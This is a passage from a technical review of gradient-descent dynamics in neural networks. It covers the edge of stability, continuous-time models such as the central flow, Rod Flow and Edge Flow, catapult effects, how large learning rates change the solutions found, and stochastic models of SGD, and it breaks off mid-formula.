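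The identity is exact, but the result also depends on the sum of squared step lengths diverging. The identity also holds on a parabola with ηS = 1.9, where the curvature stays at 1.9/η. GD converges there, so the sum is finite and the result doesn't require the curvature to rise. The result shows where the curvature must go if the weights keep moving far enough, but not why neural networks sharpen enough to keep them moving.

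It is also unclear why, before the edge of stability, gradient flow approximates GD so much better than Elkabetz and Cohen's bound guarantees.

### Beyond full-batch training

The edge of stability may be partly specific to full-batch GD, which hardly anyone uses to train large networks. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same network with SGD, large batches gave nearly the full-batch result, but smaller batches led to lower sharpness. With batches of eight and cross-entropy loss, the sharpness fell during most of training, so the full-batch rule that it settles near 2/η does not apply there.

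For gradient flow, though, the exact value matters less than whether the learning rate limits the curvature at all, because the flow has no such limit. Changing the learning rate during a run tests this, as in the full-batch experiment where the limit went from 200 to 300. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports the equivalent test for minibatch training. Lowering the learning rate or the momentum, or increasing the batch size, let a minibatch version of sharpness rise to a higher plateau, except in a group of runs where the network had already nearly converged. Lee and Lee, using random batches of 4,096 images, likewise found that at high learning rates the sharpness was inversely proportional to the rescaled learning rate.

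The third-order argument gives a reason to expect this. Random noise also moves the weights back and forth along steep directions, and the average of x² is positive whatever causes the movement. Cohen notes that SGD fluctuates even when the sharpness is below 2/η, so the downward push on the sharpness begins earlier than in full-batch training.

These results make the objection hard to sustain for small networks trained with SGD. Large language models differ in size, data and optimizer, so they must be tested separately. One could restart training from a checkpoint with a much lower learning rate, adjust the batch size to keep the noise comparable, and measure the curvature that limits stability for the optimizer in use. If that curvature rose and the weights took a different path, the original learning rate had been limiting the curvature. If neither happened, the objection would hold for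 that model, at least at that stage of training.

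## Continuous-time models that allow for oscillation

Regis and Chewi point out in *Rod Flow* (2026) that no first-order differential equation for the weights can follow their jumps at the edge of stability. But some quantities, such as the midpoint of consecutive iterates and the squared distance between them, change slowly even while the weights jump, so continuous-time models can still describe them.

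Another way to allow oscillation is to let the weights take complex values. The exact exponent for a parabola, ln(1 − ηS), is then defined even when ηS is above 1. At ηS = 2.1, it equals ln 1.1 + iπ, and its exponential is −1.1, the correct factor for a GD step. Rosca and colleagues proposed a complex-valued flow in 2023. It can oscillate, but according to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, it cannot track GD's long-term path at the edge of stability.

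### The central flow

The central flow describes the average path of the weights and leaves out the jumps. Its derivation starts from the gradient averaged over a two-step oscillation, ∇L + ½x²∇S, where x is the displacement along the top Hessian eigenvector and S is the sharpness. Since the oscillation grows and shrinks during training, replace x² with its average over a longer stretch, σ². The averaged weights then follow

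dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

with one unit of time per GD step. The average displacement is zero, so σ² is the variance of the oscillation.

To find σ², use the chain rule to get the rate at which the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The first term is progressive sharpening, and the second is the reduction that the oscillation causes. In experiments the sharpness stops rising at about 2/η, so the two terms must cancel there. This leaves one possible value:

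σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

If this value is negative, moving downhill already lowers the sharpness, so σ² is zero and the weights follow gradient flow away from the limit. Below the limit, σ² is also zero. The derivation of the central flow therefore assumes that the sharpness levels off at 2/η and solves for the oscillation needed to keep it there.

The central flow and GD behave differently on the earlier two-weight loss L = ½cx² − αc, with η = 0.01 and α = 200. Under the central flow, the curvature c rises by 2 per step until it reaches 200 and then stays there, with σ² = 2α = 400. Under GD, c swung between 133 and 235. The central flow's σ² still matches the average of x² under GD over any cycle that returns c to its starting value. Each GD step changes c by η(α − ½x²), so x² must average exactly 2α over such a cycle.

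### Several directions and the stable region

When several Hessian eigenvalues are at 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces the single variance:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½∇⟨H(w), Σ⟩]

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, and the gradient treats Σ as fixed. Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may involve only directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and Σ must be a covariance matrix, with no negative variances. Finding Σ requires solving a semidefinite complementarity problem, a type of convex optimization problem, at every moment of the flow. The solution also lets an eigenvalue drop below 2/η when gradient flow would lower it.

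The central flow has a simpler reading. With one unstable direction, substituting the formula for σ² gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the weights move along the surface where S = 2/η. With any number of unstable directions, the central flow is gradient flow confined to the stable region, the set of weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η. Raising the learning rate speeds up training but shrinks this region.

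If θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S, the loss along this path changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖² sin²θ

which is never positive, and never faster than gradient flow's rate of descent from the same point. The loss that GD actually records is higher, because its iterates sit on the walls of the valley instead of the floor. The average excess is σ²/η for one direction, or the sum of the variances divided by η for several. A jagged loss curve is thus a smoothly falling curve plus a contribution from the oscillation.

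### Accuracy on real networks

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* tests the central flow by starting it and GD from the same weights on six architectures. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer were trained on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and Mamba) were trained to sort. Each of the six was trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy. The distance between GD and the central flow generally stayed small, and was much smaller than that between GD and gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillation in each unstable direction. The networks' outputs under GD and the central flow generally matched too, whereas under gradient flow they developed differently. This is the most relevant result for predicting a network's behavior rather than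 its exact weights.

The central flow matches GD less closely as η grows. In one convolutional network, the flow still captured the loss curve at the largest of three learning rates, but the network's output on a test image was visibly different from its output under GD. At very large rates GD sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. ReLU units and max pooling put kinks in the loss, which often makes the approximation poor. The flow also tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared loss, and nobody has explained why. This matters in practice because language models are trained with cross-entropy.

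### Giving the oscillation its own equation

The central flow sets the size of the oscillation instantly. In GD the oscillation takes time to grow, so the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then swings around it. Several models from 2026 reproduce these swings by adding a separate equation for the oscillation. The leveling-off at 2/η then follows from the equations rather than being assumed.

Rod Flow treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod, at w̄ + δ and w̄ − δ. The half-length δ reverses sign at every step, but the matrix δδᵀ does not. The center w̄ moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends, apart from a small correction for the step size η. The matrix grows with the outer products of those gradients and decays at a fixed rate. When the center is at the minimum of a parabola with curvature S, the squared half-length grows at the rate ½(ηS)² − 2, which is positive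 exactly when S exceeds 2/η.

Regis and Chewi first tested Rod Flow only on networks that had already settled at the edge of stability. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) started it earlier in training and found that it missed the onset of this regime, with the sharpness rising past 2/η as it does under gradient flow. Before the onset, the gradients at the ends of the rod mostly reflect steady downhill movement. They keep the rod's length nearly constant, so it does not start growing exponentially when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

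Marion's own model, Edge Flow, has separate equations for the center, the direction of the oscillation and its size x. The center again follows the average gradient at the two ends, and the direction turns toward the top Hessian eigenvector. The third equation comes from the behavior of GD on a parabola, where each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηS. Ignoring the sign, the factor is ηS − 1, which exceeds 1 by ηS − 2. In continuous time this becomes

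dx/dt = (ηS − 2)x

The overshoot occurs because x takes time to grow. Marion trained a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer with both losses, and Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and the fading swings in all six cases. In the one case that also included the central flow, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to GD, so the extra detail made little difference to the path of the weights.

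Edge Flow suggests that the loss spikes that often mark the onset occur because the center overshoots. When x grows suddenly, the center must turn sharply, and a full-size step carries it too far. In a small network, splitting each step of the center into eight smaller ones suppressed the spike without disturbing the control of sharpness. At η = 0.4, GD diverged within a few steps, while Edge Flow with four substeps continued training.

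### The limit in which the central flow is exact

The argument for the central flow is informal, and the usual way to make such an argument precise, letting η go to zero, is useless here. The limit 2/η would go to infinity and training would never reach it. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, keeps η fixed and changes the loss instead:

L = g + εh

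The function g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, and εh is a gentle slope that moves the weights along the floor. As ε goes to zero, GD approaches the central flow, which is the gradient flow of h along the floor, confined to the part where the sharpness of g is at most 2/η.

Three time scales separate in this limit. The oscillation changes sign at every step, a cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The oscillation and the swings in sharpness are about √ε in size, so both vanish in the limit, but their effect on the path remains.

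Berthier obtains this result by matching terms of the same order in ε, which does not prove convergence, and describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also assumes that GD stays in the stable region in the limit, which can fail. In an extreme case, with the loss ½cx² − αc, η = 0.01 and a start at c = 100 and x = 1, the first step puts x at exactly zero. It stays there, so GD never oscillates and c grows without bound, past the stability threshold of 2/η = 200. In Berthier's own counterexample, x becomes extremely small instead of zero, and GD goes far past the threshold before the oscillation returns, so violently that training diverges. Adding a slight slope across the valley restored the agreement between GD and the central flow. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance of this kind, which could also come from noise or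 numerical error.

The small oscillation that survives in GD before the onset seems to come from rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ in ordinary computer arithmetic, according to a later paper by Regis and Chewi, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). Without such errors, their model reacted too late, so they set a minimum size for the oscillation. Edge Flow uses a similar minimum.

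Berthier's analysis also explains why the sharpness keeps fluctuating once several eigenvalues are at the limit. With a single eigenvalue at the limit, the swings in neural networks settle into a steady oscillation. Keeping several there generally requires oscillation in several directions, but at any moment the weights jump back and forth along a single line, so that line has to keep turning.

### Two flows from one function

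The same paper by Regis and Chewi derives both Rod Flow and the central flow from the edge coupling, a function of two sets of weights that Litman introduced:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting the function's derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is a GD step from w to w′. Setting its derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a GD step from w′ back to w. The function is therefore stationary exactly where GD either stays at one point or alternates between two.

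Moving the midpoint downhill on this function and the half-length uphill produces a corrected Rod Flow:

dw̄/dt = −½η[∇L(w̄ + δ) + ∇L(w̄ − δ)]

dδ/dt = ½η[∇L(w̄ + δ) − ∇L(w̄ − δ)] − 2δ

The steady downhill part of the gradient cancels in the second equation, so this version does detect the onset. For small δ along the top eigenvector, the equation reduces to Edge Flow's growth law. To derive the central flow, Regis and Chewi approximate the loss to second order around the midpoint and choose the oscillation that keeps the sharpness within its limit at every moment.

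The central flow is then Rod Flow averaged over the cycles of rising and falling sharpness. Regis and Chewi checked this in a network with two eigenvalues at the limit by comparing δδᵀ with the central flow's Σ. The distance between the two matrices, on a scale where values near 1 mean they are very different, was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 after averaging over 250 steps. They also derive versions of both flows for momentum and Adam, while the 2025 paper had covered RMSProp.

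### Errors and costs

| Model | Treatment of the oscillation | Main work per integration step | Sharpness at the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | none | one gradient | keeps rising |
| Central flow | covariance that holds sharpness at the limit | top eigenvectors, third derivatives and an optimization problem | stops at 2/η |
| Rod Flow, first version | matrix with its own equation | gradients, Hessian-vector products and matrix factorization | keeps rising |
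| Rod Flow, corrected | vector with its own equation | two gradients | overshoots, then swings around 2/η |
| Edge Flow | direction and size, each with its own equation | two gradients and one Hessian-vector product | overshoots, then swings around 2/η |

A Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as a gradient, so Edge Flow uses about three times as much compute as GD with one integration step per GD step, and about 24 times as much with the eight substeps that Marion used by default. The compute for the central flow also grows with the square of the number of eigenvalues at the limit. The purpose of these models is to understand training rather than to save compute.

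In their later paper, Regis and Chewi compared the models on three networks trained with squared loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They started the flows shortly before the onset and ran them well past it. Every model that allowed for oscillation stayed more than ten times closer to the center of GD's path than gradient flow did. The corrected Rod Flow was the most accurate of these models on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, with an error three to four times smaller than the next best. On a vision transformer, the errors of these models were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly ahead. Berthier, writing before the corrected Rod Flow, had judged the gain from modeling the cycles to be minor because the predicted cycles often have the wrong size or timing. The results on the first two networks count against that judgment. For most theoretical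 purposes, though, replacing gradient flow with any of these models matters far more than which one is chosen.

The errors grow as training proceeds. In a longer run of the fully connected network, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit, then doubled when a third did. Both Rod Flow and the central flow were still more than ten times closer to GD than gradient flow was.

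### Where the models fail

Sudden spikes are a problem for all of these models. Regis and Chewi note that the size of the gradient occasionally jumps by orders of magnitude in large networks, and they argue that no differential equation can capture such jumps. Tests of the central flow also showed that very large spikes can push GD onto a different path.

A smaller discrepancy is that GD's sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η once several eigenvalues are at the limit. The central flow does not allow sharpness to exceed 2/η, and Edge Flow reproduces only part of the excess. Marion hypothesizes that the excess has little effect on the loss or the solution that training reaches.

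It is harder to judge whether the flow holds for large networks. Marion's largest network had 661,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* argues that the flow should hold at larger scales because the edge of stability looks much the same in small and large experiments, but simulating the flow has required too much compute for a direct test.

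The most serious limitation of these models is that they all describe full-batch training and so leave out minibatch noise. With random batches, it is unclear whether SGD fluctuates around the solution of any deterministic equation. An equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs even if it could not predict the weights. Existing SDE models do not solve this problem, because with full batches they reduce to gradient flow.

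### What happens to theorems about gradient flow

Apart from the small-step errors, a theorem about gradient flow remains a reasonable guide to full-batch GD until the sharpness reaches 2/η. After that, the theorem needs a new proof that includes the added force or, equivalently, confines the weights to the stable region. Whether the theorem still holds depends on which property of gradient flow the original proof uses.

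The loss still never increases along the averaged weights, by the formula with sin²θ, though it can increase between individual iterates. The minimum-norm result for linear models with squared loss also still holds, because their Hessian is constant, so ∇S is zero and there is no added force.

Conservation laws generally do not survive. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the added force changes a² − b² near the curve of solutions at the rate

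d(a² − b²)/dt = −2ησ²(a² − b²)

so the "conserved" quantity decays for as long as the weights oscillate. Hofmann's factor of 1 − η²r² per GD step, with r = ab − 1, agrees. A displacement x across the valley makes r² about Sx², which is 2x²/η at the edge of stability, so a² − b² loses a fraction 2ηx² per step.

Any proof that uses such a law to find where training ends therefore needs a new argument, as does any proof in which training ends at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, which the central flow cannot reach. That argument must include how the particular network's sharpness depends on its weights. The central flow does not provide this, because it treats the loss as a black box and contains no information about which functions a network can represent at low sharpness.

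## How large steps change the solution that is found

A minimum with sharpness above 2/η is an unstable fixed point of gradient descent. Regis and Chewi note that the weights would stay there if they landed on it exactly, but even the smallest displacement grows. When gradient flow ends at such a minimum, gradient descent has to end somewhere else, which can change what the network computes.

### A run that cannot stay at a sharp minimum

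Suppose the earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(ab − 1)², starts at a = 4, b = 0.2. Its output ab is 0.8, close to the target of 1. Gradient flow moves the weights only slightly, ending near a = 4.00, b = 0.25, where the sharpness is 16.1. This exceeds the stability limit for GD with η = 0.2, which is 2/η = 10. Near the flow's minimum, each GD step multiplies the error r = ab − 1 by about 1 − 0.2 × 16.1, or −2.2.

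| Step | a | b | Output ab | Error r | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 0.78 | 3.12 | 2.12 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 3.64 | −0.90 | −3.29 | −4.29 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 2.22 | 6.38 | 5.38 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 0.48 | −0.87 | −0.42 | −1.42 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −0.21 | −0.68 | 0.14 | −0.86 | 0.51 |
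| 15 | −0.71 | −0.94 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 1.38 |
| 20 | −0.89 | −1.08 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 1.95 |
| Limit | −0.91 | −1.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.04 |

The error grows for five steps, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 14.5. The sixth step brings both weights close to zero. GD then settles at a nearly balanced minimum with a sharpness of 2.04.

Write λ for a² + b², which equals the sharpness at a minimum. Multiplying out one GD step gives two exact equations:

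r(next) = r(1 − ηλ + η²r·ab)

λ(next) = λ + ηr(ηrλ − 4ab)

While r is small, the first equation is the unstable parabola, and λ hardly changes. Once r is large, ab is roughly r, and the change in λ is roughly ηr²(ηλ − 4). This change is negative while ηλ is below 4 (here it starts at 3.2), and its size grows with the square of the error r, so the curvature λ collapses suddenly.

The final sharpness is far below the limit of 2/η = 10, so the limit is only an upper bound on GD's final sharpness. How far below it GD ends depends on the loss. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, analyzed losses ℓ(ab) whose minimum is at zero output and whose slope never exceeds 1. On these losses, GD ends with a sharpness of approximately 2/η or the flow's final sharpness, whichever is smaller. The bounded slope keeps the jumps small, so the sharpness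 falls gradually to the limit and stops there. With squared loss, the slope grows with the error, and a single large step can move the weights to a point where the sharpness is well below the limit.

As in the earlier run, the flow and GD end with the same function, and their networks differ only internally. The value passed from the first weight to the second is 0.25 times the input in the flow's network and −1.10 times the input in GD's.

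### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this episode the catapult. They solved a wider version of the same model, a linear network with n hidden neurons and a target of zero, and found three ranges of learning rate. If λ₀ is the curvature at initialization:

- Below 2/λ₀, the curvature barely moves and a wide network trains almost like a linear model.
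- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss first grows exponentially, the curvature falls below 2/η, and training then converges to a flatter minimum.
- Above 4/λ₀, the loss diverges.

For the run above, λ₀ is 16, so the middle range is roughly 0.125 to 0.25. In a network of width n, the catapult takes on the order of log n steps, because the output has to grow to about √n before it affects the curvature. The catapult therefore disappears if the width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed.

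They measure curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a weight update on one example changes the output on others. In wide networks, this eigenvalue is close to the sharpness. They tested the predictions with SGD and squared loss on a fully connected network learning MNIST digits and on a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, learning CIFAR-10. In both, the curvature dropped below 2/η when the learning rate was in the middle range, and the spike in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The upper limit of that range was higher than predicted, about 12/λ₀ for networks with ReLU units.

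The evidence that catapults improve accuracy is less consistent. When every run had the same number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from learning rates above 2/λ₀. Small learning rates cover less distance in a fixed number of steps, so Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared runs with equal η × steps, the running time in gradient-flow units. The Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀ when every run switched to the same low learning rate at the end. A plain convolutional network did equally well at all learning rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature. Flatter minima therefore came with better generalization in only some of these experiments.

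A theory of gradient flow may still be useful after a catapult if the flow starts from the weights the catapult reaches. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a network with its linear approximation after ten steps, and the approximation matched the real network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. In the two-weight run, the flow started from step 6 ends at a sharpness of 2.07, compared with 2.04 for GD. However, a catapult at initialization happens once, while progressive sharpening can push a network over the limit repeatedly.

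Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, seems to make catapults bigger. In *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that GD with momentum reached much flatter minima than plain GD at large learning rates. They hypothesize that momentum prolongs the self-stabilizing effect of the oscillation.

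### Different steps, different functions

A diagonal linear network is the simplest model in which the step size changes what the network computes. It is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When there are more inputs than examples, the size of the starting weights determines which exact fit gradient flow reaches. If every uᵢ starts at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero, with α small, gradient flow goes approximately to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero. It goes to the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients when α is large.

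Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved what replaces this rule when the steps are finite. If training converges to an exact fit, then apart from a small perturbation that fit solves the same minimization problem as under the flow, but each coefficient has its own effective α:

αᵢ² = α² · Π |1 − η²gᵢ²|

The product runs over all the steps, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ at each step. A GD step multiplies a² − b² by the same factor in the two-weight network. For small α, the quantity being minimized is roughly the sum of ln(1/αᵢ)·|βᵢ|. A coefficient with large slopes during training ends up with a smaller αᵢ, so it is penalized more heavily.

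With full-batch GD, large steps work against sparsity. At the start of training, the slope for each coefficient is roughly proportional to its true value, so large steps penalize the coefficients that the sparse solution needs. When SGD draws one example at a time, the squared slopes are about equal on average for every coefficient, so the penalty is nearly uniform and favors the sparse solution. In an experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, of which three mattered, raising the step size made GD's test loss worse and SGD's better. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverged. An ordinary linear model can represent the same functions, but its fit does not depend on the step size, so the effect comes from how the weights encode the function.

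Ahn and colleagues found a task that requires ReLU units with a negative bias, which the small-step solution lacks. Each input is a list of d noisy numbers, one of which also carries a signal whose sign is the label. The negative bias b makes a unit respond only above a threshold, so a good network can use it to ignore small values. The only trainable parameters in the simplified network are b and two output weights, one for positive signals and one for negative signals.

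With d = 200, the bias hardly changed at η = 0.000025 or 0.00025. At η = 0.0025 it fell clearly, while the loss rose and fell and the sum of the output weights oscillated. Test accuracy also improved with the learning rate. Every run had the same η × steps, so the bias did not stay nearly constant at the small learning rates because those runs covered less of the flow.

To explain this, Ahn and colleagues approximated the early part of training by a model with two variables: b and A, where A is d times the sum of the output weights. Gradient flow brings A to zero before b has moved by more than about 1/d². At that point the curvature in the direction of A is d²g(b)²/2, where g(b) is the average output of a ReLU unit with bias b when its input is pure noise. Since g(0)² = 1/(2π), the curvature at b = 0 is d²/(4π), and it exceeds 2/η when

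η > 8π/d²

For d = 200, the threshold step size is about 0.00063. Below it, GD ends where the flow does. Above it, A oscillates, and the curvature can fall only if g(b) shrinks, which requires a negative bias. At η = 10π/d², for example, b must end below −0.087. The theorem covers only the two-variable model, but experiments on the full network show a sharp transition near the predicted value. Gradient flow therefore incorrectly predicts what the network learns above the threshold, and shrinking the steps to follow the flow more closely prevents GD from learning the negative bias.

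### Functions that a stable minimum can represent

Instead of following the path, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, asked which functions GD could possibly settle on. They studied networks with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss. Such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces. When it fits its data exactly, its sharpness S satisfies

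S ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx

The integral adds up how much the slope of f changes from piece to piece, and the weight g(x), different from the g(b) above, is largest in the middle of the data and vanishes at the edges. Combining this with S ≤ 2/η gives

∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½

A larger learning rate tightens the bound on how much the learned function can bend, however many neurons the network has. Qiao and colleagues extended this bound to networks that do not fit the training data exactly, which adds a term proportional to the square root of the loss.

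They then considered n evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. A function that passes through every label has to zigzag, and its weighted bending grows in proportion to n². GD can therefore settle on such a function only if η shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Ten times as much data lowers the largest learning rate that could permit a perfect fit to the noise by a factor of 100.

When the labels are noisy values of a true function with limited bending, they proved that the squared error away from the edges of the data falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is essentially the best possible rate, and networks that train like linear models cannot do better than n^(−2/3). They assumed that training has brought the loss below that of the true function, which was the case in their experiments. Too large a learning rate also causes errors, because the true function may then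 bend more than any stable minimum can.

This protection weakens quickly as the input dimension d grows. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved that when inputs are spread uniformly over a ball and d > 1, the worst-case error over the functions their stability bound allows cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples. Halving that lower bound takes about 45 times as much data when d = 10 and more than 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100. For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favors, the gap between training and test error falls as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

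A flat minimum can still overfit badly, because sharpness averages over the training examples. A neuron with large weights adds little to it if the neuron is active on only a few examples, and in high dimensions there are many directions in which a neuron can isolate a few points. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering and observed it in a network with 2,048 neurons trained on 512 noisy examples with ten inputs each. At a learning rate of η = 0.9, each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was 1.105, about as large as the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

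### Learning rate and memorization

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to diffusion models, which create images by learning to remove noise from them. A diffusion model that minimized its training loss exactly would reproduce only its training images. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that a large learning rate prevents this, because the memorizing solution is unstable under SGD. It leaves open whether larger learning rates also give better images. A review, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), describes both this explanation and a second one, which is that memorization of large datasets can take so long to begin that training stops well before then. If early stopping prevents memorization, training for longer would remove that protection, whereas the instability would remain for as long as the learning rate stayed high.

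Experiments with language models suggest the opposite. *TRAP* (2026) reports training open language models from the Pythia family on a collection of essays at several learning rates, stopping each run when its validation loss was lowest. Models trained at the smallest rate, 0.00001, memorized the least, even though they trained longest (nine to ten epochs for the 70-million-weight model, compared with three to five at higher rates). They also memorized the least when runs were compared at the same training loss.

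The stability theorems concern where training can settle, and these runs stopped long before that, so this result does not contradict them. At the smallest learning rate, the training loss only reached about 1.5 even in longer runs. But the result does mean that the theorems are not a reason to expect a higher learning rate to reduce memorization in language models.

### Logistic regression at any step size

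Large steps sometimes make the training path erratic without changing the solution it approaches. This can happen in logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier with the logistic loss. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that when a linear boundary separates the classes, GD converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient flow at any constant step size, under mild conditions on the data. The loss may oscillate at first, but it eventually falls at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and the direction converges at a rate of 1/log t. The constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with the step size η, so convergence may take many steps.

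Two examples of the same class, at (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), illustrate the proof. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), with w the weight along it and v the other weight. The two examples pull v in opposite directions, and the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so v can overshoot zero but never gets farther from it than η or its starting distance, whichever is larger. Meanwhile, w grows roughly as log(t)/γ. This growth flattens the loss on both examples, so the curvature eventually drops below 2/η for any η. The oscillation in v then dies out, and since v stays bounded while w does not, the direction of the weight vector converges to (1, 0).

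The exponential loss has the same limiting direction under gradient flow, but its slope is unbounded. Wu and colleagues proved that on the same two examples, with γ below 1/4, η at least 4 and suitable starting weights, v changes sign at every step and stays at least 2γ times as large as w. The loss goes to infinity, and the direction never converges. Two losses with the same limiting direction under gradient flow can therefore have very different outcomes at a large learning rate.

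If no linear boundary separates the classes, the logistic loss has its minimum at a finite point with positive curvature, and GD diverges if the step size is large enough. A penalty on large weights also makes the minimum finite, even for separable data. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, showed that GD can then reach the minimum much faster with large steps, and they identified the largest step size for which it converges from a nearby starting point. That problem has only one minimum, so the step size determines whether and how fast GD reaches it, but not where it is.

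### When a claim about the endpoint survives

If every convergent run has the same limit, as in regularized logistic regression, then to justify a claim about that limit it is enough to prove that GD converges at the learning rate in use. Most neural networks have many possible limits, so the sharpness of the predicted solution also matters. If that sharpness is above 2/η, the claim is false as a statement about the weights.

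Gradient flow may still predict the function that GD learns, even when GD cannot stay at the particular minimum that the flow reaches. The same function usually has many encodings in the weights, some flatter than others, and whether GD can settle on the function depends on the sharpness of the flattest one. In the two-weight network, the flattest encoding of the correct function has a sharpness of 2, so GD can settle on that function at any learning rate below 1. In the model of threshold neurons, the zero-bias solution has no flatter encoding, so GD cannot settle on that function when the learning rate is large. The inequality of Qiao and colleagues gives a lower bound on the sharpness of the flattest encoding for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks and adaptive optimizers to future work.

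If the sharpness at the predicted solution is below 2/η, GD can stay there, but it may not reach it. In the diagonal networks, GD drifts further from the gradient flow solution as the step size grows, even when training is stable. Whether that drift helps depends on which coefficients it penalizes.

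## Minibatch noise and its stochastic models

In the diagonal networks studied by Even and colleagues, large steps moved full-batch GD away from the sparse solution and moved one-example SGD toward it. Random batches can therefore change which solution training finds, as well as make the path noisier. The usual continuous-time model of SGD adds random noise to gradient flow. It reproduces some effects of small batches but lacks the stability limit that finite steps create.

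### From random batches to an equation

Let C(w) be the covariance of the gradient on a single, randomly chosen example. A batch of B independent examples gives the full gradient ∇L plus an error with mean zero and covariance C/B. The update multiplies this error by η, so each step adds random movement with covariance η²C/B. Independent errors add up in variance, and one unit of flow time contains 1/η steps, so the covariance per unit of time is ηC/B. Gradient flow with that much continuous noise is the SDE model:

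dw = −∇L(w) ds + √(η/B) · C(w)^½ dW

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) justifies the Gaussian form with the central limit theorem, since a batch gradient is an average over many examples.

The learning rate and the batch size appear in this equation only as the ratio η/B. Multiplying both by eight leaves the equation unchanged, and training covers the same flow time in an eighth of the steps. Engineers use this linear scaling rule to spread training over many processors.

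The model assumes that only the mean and covariance of the gradient noise matter, that successive batches are independent, and that steps are small. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the model is a weak approximation to SGD, which means that it approximates averages over many runs rather than individual paths. The error in those averages shrinks in proportion to η, but the theorem doesn't specify how small η has to be.

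A parabola with curvature S shows what goes wrong when η is not small. If the batch gradient is Sx plus noise of variance v/B, SGD ends up fluctuating around the minimum with variance

ηv / (BS(2 − ηS))

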